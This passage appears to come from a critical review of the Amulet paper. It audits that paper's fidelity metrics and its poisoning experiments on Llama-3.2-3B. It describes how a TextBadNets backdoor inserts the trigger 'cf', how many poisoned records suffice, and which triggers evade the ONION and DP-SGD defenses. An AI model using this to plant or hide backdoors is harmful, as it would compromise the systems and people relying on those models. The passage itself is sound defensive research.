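Waheed and colleagues also report correct fidelity, the share of agreements that are also correct, and found that it usually falls as the perturbation budget rises. The metric is meant to distinguish an attacker who copies a model's knowledge from one who also copies its mistakes.

For two classes, anyone can check the published figures. When the victim and stolen models disagree, exactly one of them is right. If both are right on a share B of the test records and they disagree on a share D, their accuracies therefore add up to 2B + D, which gives

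B = (victim accuracy + stolen accuracy − D) / 2

In the outlier test, the undefended Census victim had an accuracy of 84.60%, the stolen model had 84.56%, and they disagreed on 0.88% of records:

B = (84.60 + 84.56 − 0.88) / 2 = 84.14

The paper reports a correct fidelity of 84.14%, the same value as B. But B is a share of all test records, while correct fidelity is defined as a share of the agreements, so it should be 84.14 / 0.9912 = 84.89%. The undefended LFW figure in the same test, 78.46%, is also a share of all records. In the adversarial training test, the published figures follow the definition. For Census with a budget of 0.01, B is 80.16%, and dividing it by the fidelity of 95.30% gives 84.11%, which matches the published 84.10% apart from rounding.

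The two sets of figures therefore can't be compared directly. On Census, doing so gives an error of less than a point, but the error grows as fidelity falls. For CIFAR-10, correct fidelity without a defense is 77.73% in the outlier test, and dividing this by the fidelity of 86.52% gives 89.84%. In the adversarial training test, correct fidelity with a budget of 0.01 is 88.14%, so it fell slightly. Without the division, it would appear to have risen by ten points.

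When the two models agree on nearly every input, correct fidelity is almost the same as the victim's accuracy. For LFW at the largest budget, the two figures are 66.02% and 65.99%. A fall in correct fidelity in these tests therefore mostly means that the defense made the victim less accurate, which the accuracy column already shows.

### Shared code and repeated runs

Amulet makes this kind of checking easier. Waheed and colleagues provide an example pipeline for each module and recommend how to run it. Building the library from source also installs matching versions of the GPU software. Two groups that use the same release and settings can rule out many of the small code differences that make published attacks hard to compare, which leaves fewer possible causes if their results differ.

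Repeated runs help account for chance variation in training. A single run could easily have given a misleading result for race on LFW, where standard errors were three to six points.

Ten runs with the same settings measure only the chance variation under those settings. Undefended Census models in two of the tests differ by 2.65 points in accuracy, roughly four times the standard error, presumably because something in the setup changed. Repeating either test alone would not have revealed this. More runs also can't make up for a missing control or a defense that failed to train. If every user runs the same weak offline membership attack, they will all underestimate the risk.

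The first version of the paper defined correct fidelity inconsistently, despite the shared code. Public code lets others find the cause of such a mismatch, but someone still has to examine the code, and preferably reproduce the result with a separate implementation.

The tests also cover only two of the 14 pairs that Waheed and colleagues list as unexplored or partly explored in the first version of their paper.

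## Poisoning tests on a language model

In the current version of their paper, Waheed and colleagues extended Amulet to text and ran two poisoning tests on a language model. They tested an intended interaction by using a defense built to stop text backdoors, and an unintended one by checking whether DP-SGD, a privacy defense, stops the same backdoor.

Amulet's developers added a dataset class for tokenized text (text split into numbered word pieces, the form a language model takes as input), a wrapper that lets Amulet treat a language model as a classifier, the attack TextBadNets and the defense ONION. They report that no existing attack, defense or metric had to change. DP-SGD, which they had previously run only on images and tables, also worked unchanged. This is good evidence for the shared interface, but the test was fairly easy because the same people wrote the library and the extension,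 and a text classifier, like an image classifier, takes an input and returns a label.

The wrapper uses low-rank adapters, which make it cheap to train a large model for a new task. The developer leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

adapted matrix = W + BA

Waheed and colleagues used rank 8, so B has eight columns and A has eight rows. If W is 3,000 by 3,000, training adjusts 48,000 numbers instead of nine million. The wrapper also adds a classification head, a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a sentence into a score for each label.

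### ONION against a text backdoor

The victim model is Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from Meta. It labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Waheed and colleagues trained it on the 67,349 training records of SST-2, a standard dataset, and tested it on another 872 sentences. To poison a record, TextBadNets inserts the meaningless word "cf" at a random position and gives the sentence the attacker's chosen label. The researchers poisoned between 6 and 3,367 records (0.01% to 5%) and compared victims trained on clean data, on poisoned data, and on poisoned data with a defense. They ran each configuration five times.

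With 67 poisoned records, the attack succeeded on 98.3% of triggered sentences, and the model's accuracy on normal sentences stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's 95.8%. With six records, the attack succeeded 19.2% of the time on average, and individual runs ranged from 2.1% to 33.9%.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built their defense on the fact that a stray word makes a sentence less fluent. A small language model, GPT-2, first computes the sentence's perplexity, which is higher when the text is more surprising to the model. It then repeats this with each word left out in turn:

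suspicion score of a word = perplexity of the sentence − perplexity without the word

A word like "cf" gets a high score because the sentence reads much better without it. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold, which the defender sets as low as possible without hurting accuracy on normal sentences.

In Amulet's test, ONION removed the trigger from every triggered sentence. With 67 poisoned records, attack success fell to 8.0%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Across all five poison rates, attack success stayed between 6.8% and 8.3%, and accuracy fell by one to two points. The remaining successes are probably ordinary errors, because the defended victim gets about 6% of normal sentences wrong, and some mistakes will match the attacker's label even without a backdoor. The clean victim's success rate on triggered sentences would confirm this, but Waheed and colleagues report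 only its accuracy.

They consider these results consistent with ONION's original evaluation, in which, by their summary, ONION cut attack success rates to the single or low double digits. ONION did less well on SST-2 in the preprint by Qi and colleagues. When rare words were the triggers against BERT, an older and much smaller language model, ONION reduced the success rate from 100% to 38%. No attack tested on SST-2 had its success rate reduced below 20%. Missed triggers accounted for many of the remaining successes. ONION failed to delete the trigger from 222 of 912 poisoned sentences, and the attack worked on all of them. It worked on 18% of the other 690.

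Amulet may have gotten a better result partly because it used ONION differently. In their main tests, Qi and colleagues cleaned only the sentences given to a model that already had a backdoor. Waheed and colleagues also cleaned the training data, so their defended model probably never learned the backdoor.

The trigger was also an easy one for ONION. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports that ONION performs poorly when the trigger is a grammatical structure, because no single word stands out. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION also fails on IMDB film reviews, which are long, and that it takes longer as texts get longer, because GPT-2 has to score the text again for each word left out. An attacker who expected ONION would choose a different trigger, but Amulet has no second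 text attack to test that.

### DP-SGD against the same backdoor

DP-SGD changes the training process and leaves the data alone. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute a gradient for each one, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that the record calls for.
2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed clipping limit.
3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise in proportion to the clipping limit.
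4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.

The result is a guarantee about any two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For any set of possible models S,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget in adversarial training, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, a budget of 1 means that one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7. A budget of 8 gives a far weaker guarantee, because it allows a factor of almost 3,000.

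Private training with adapters was already an established technique for language models, as *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes. Waheed and colleagues used it to see what happens to the backdoor:

| Poisoned records | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, budget 8 | Attack success, budget 1 | Accuracy, budget 8 | Accuracy, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
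| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

DP-SGD nearly eliminates the backdoor at 67 poisoned records, roughly halves its success rate at 673 and has almost no effect at 3,367. Waheed and colleagues point out that testing only one of these counts would give the wrong idea about the defense. This is a good reason to vary attack strength in any interaction test.

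Compared with the clean victim, private training lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points at a privacy budget of 8 and 7.6 points at a budget of 1. This fits a remark in *SafeLM* (2026) that language models get significantly worse at predicting text when the budget is below 3. Lowering the budget to 1 added little protection from the backdoor. Waheed and colleagues say the smaller budget suppresses the attack more wherever the defense works, but each of these differences between the two budgets is less than twice its standard error.

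DP-SGD's lower attack success rate, 2.0% against ONION's 8.0%, is also not enough to conclude that it is the better defense. At a budget of 1, the victim model trained with DP-SGD misclassifies about 10% of normal sentences but gives only 2% of triggered sentences the attacker's label. It seems to be biased toward the other label, which would lower the attack success rate with or without a backdoor.

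### Does the privacy guarantee explain the protection?

Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern with a result from Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. If changing one record can shift the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, then changing k records can shift it by at most e^(kε). To reduce the expected cost of an attack by a factor τ, the attacker therefore has to change at least this many records:

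k ≥ (1/ε) log τ

The cost can be any nonnegative measure of how far the model is from what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, it could be the share of triggered sentences on which the attack fails.

Waheed and colleagues don't put their own numbers into the formula. At a privacy budget of 1, six records could reduce the cost by a factor of up to e^6, or about 400, and 67 records by up to e^67, or about 10^29. A nearly perfect attack, which reduces failures from 98% to 1%, needs a factor of only 98. Since ln 98 is about 4.6, the formula doesn't rule out such an attack with five records at this budget, or with a single record at a budget of 8.

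This formula also assumes that δ is zero, which isn't true of DP-SGD. Ma and colleagues derived a weaker bound for a positive δ, under which an attacker might be able to reduce the cost all the way to zero. Letting τ grow without limit in their formula gives the number of records this would take at minimum:

k ≥ (1/ε) log(1 + (e^ε − 1) J / (δM))

Here J is the expected cost without poisoning and M is the highest possible cost. If J is close to M and δ is 10^−5, a common choice, the answer is 13 records at a budget of 1 and 3 at a budget of 8. With more records than that, the guarantee doesn't exclude a perfect attack.

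The bound fits the general trend, since protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. It doesn't explain why DP-SGD still works at 67 poisoned records, but it doesn't rule this out, because it covers the worst possible attack and TextBadNets is evidently much weaker. The bound also gives no reason to expect such similar results at the two privacy budgets, because the minimum number of poisoned records needed for a perfect attack drops from 13 at a budget of 1 to three at a budget of 8.

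Ma and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments with small regression models, where private training resisted poisoning better than the theoretical bound guaranteed. They suggested that the bound might be loose because it ignores how a particular model learns, or that their attacks might not be strong enough. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) applied the connection between privacy and poisoning in reverse, using poisoning attacks to investigate whether DP-SGD gives better privacy in practice than its formal analysis guarantees.

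### Clipping, noise and earlier evidence

The effect of clipping and noise on the gradients is a better explanation. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned records tend to produce gradients that are larger than those from clean records and point in different directions. Clipping limits the difference in size. In a simple model trained on shopping records, it reduced the success rate of an attack with a single poisoned record from 47% to 9%.

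When the attacker could use several poisoned records, gradient clipping alone left the attack's success rate above 94%, because many small gradients pointing in the same direction still add up. Adding enough noise cut the rate to 7%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy. The language model results fit this explanation, since the share of records pushing the model toward the backdoor rises from one in 1,000 with 67 poisoned records to one in 20 with 3,367.

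Waheed and colleagues overstate this study's finding when they cite it as attributing the benefit of DP-SGD to clipping alone. Noise gave no extra protection against attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, but it was necessary to stop the attack with several poisoned records. For the language model, the similar results at the two privacy budgets suggest that clipping matters more than noise, provided that both runs used the same clipping limit. A run with clipping but no noise would test this.

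Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that differential privacy isn't itself a defense against poisoning and that much of its apparent success comes from robust learning algorithms. The Amulet results are compatible with this argument, because the privacy guarantee is too weak to explain the protection at 67 records. According to Waheed and colleagues, the 2021 study also shows that private models can be more vulnerable than ordinary ones.

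The results still add to earlier work. Hong and colleagues found that DP-SGD could help even without a meaningful privacy guarantee, whereas Waheed and colleagues found that it strongly suppressed poisoning at a privacy budget of 1, which does provide a meaningful guarantee. Xu, Wang and colleagues had already studied the same type of defense for text classifiers in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (2021). Waheed and colleagues don't cite that paper, but they tested a modern model with three billion parameters.

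### How many records an attacker needs

The value of the protection at 67 records depends on how many records an attacker can insert. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

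They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records made little difference to the attack, so its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the data.

Waheed and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so their tests can't show whether the results depend on the number of poisoned records or on their share of the training set. If DP-SGD's protection also depends on the number, several hundred poisoned records would be enough to get past it in a dataset of any size, and inserting that many gets easier as datasets grow. If it depends on the share, the defense would be more useful on larger datasets. Repeating the test on half of SST-2 with the same numbers of poisoned records would help distinguish the two.

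These tests cover one model, one task with two possible labels and one attack with a single trigger word. They don't cover text generation, where a backdoor could make a model write harmful instructions or insecure code. Amulet's attack success rate would need a new definition for generated text, because it measures how often the victim model predicts the attacker's label.
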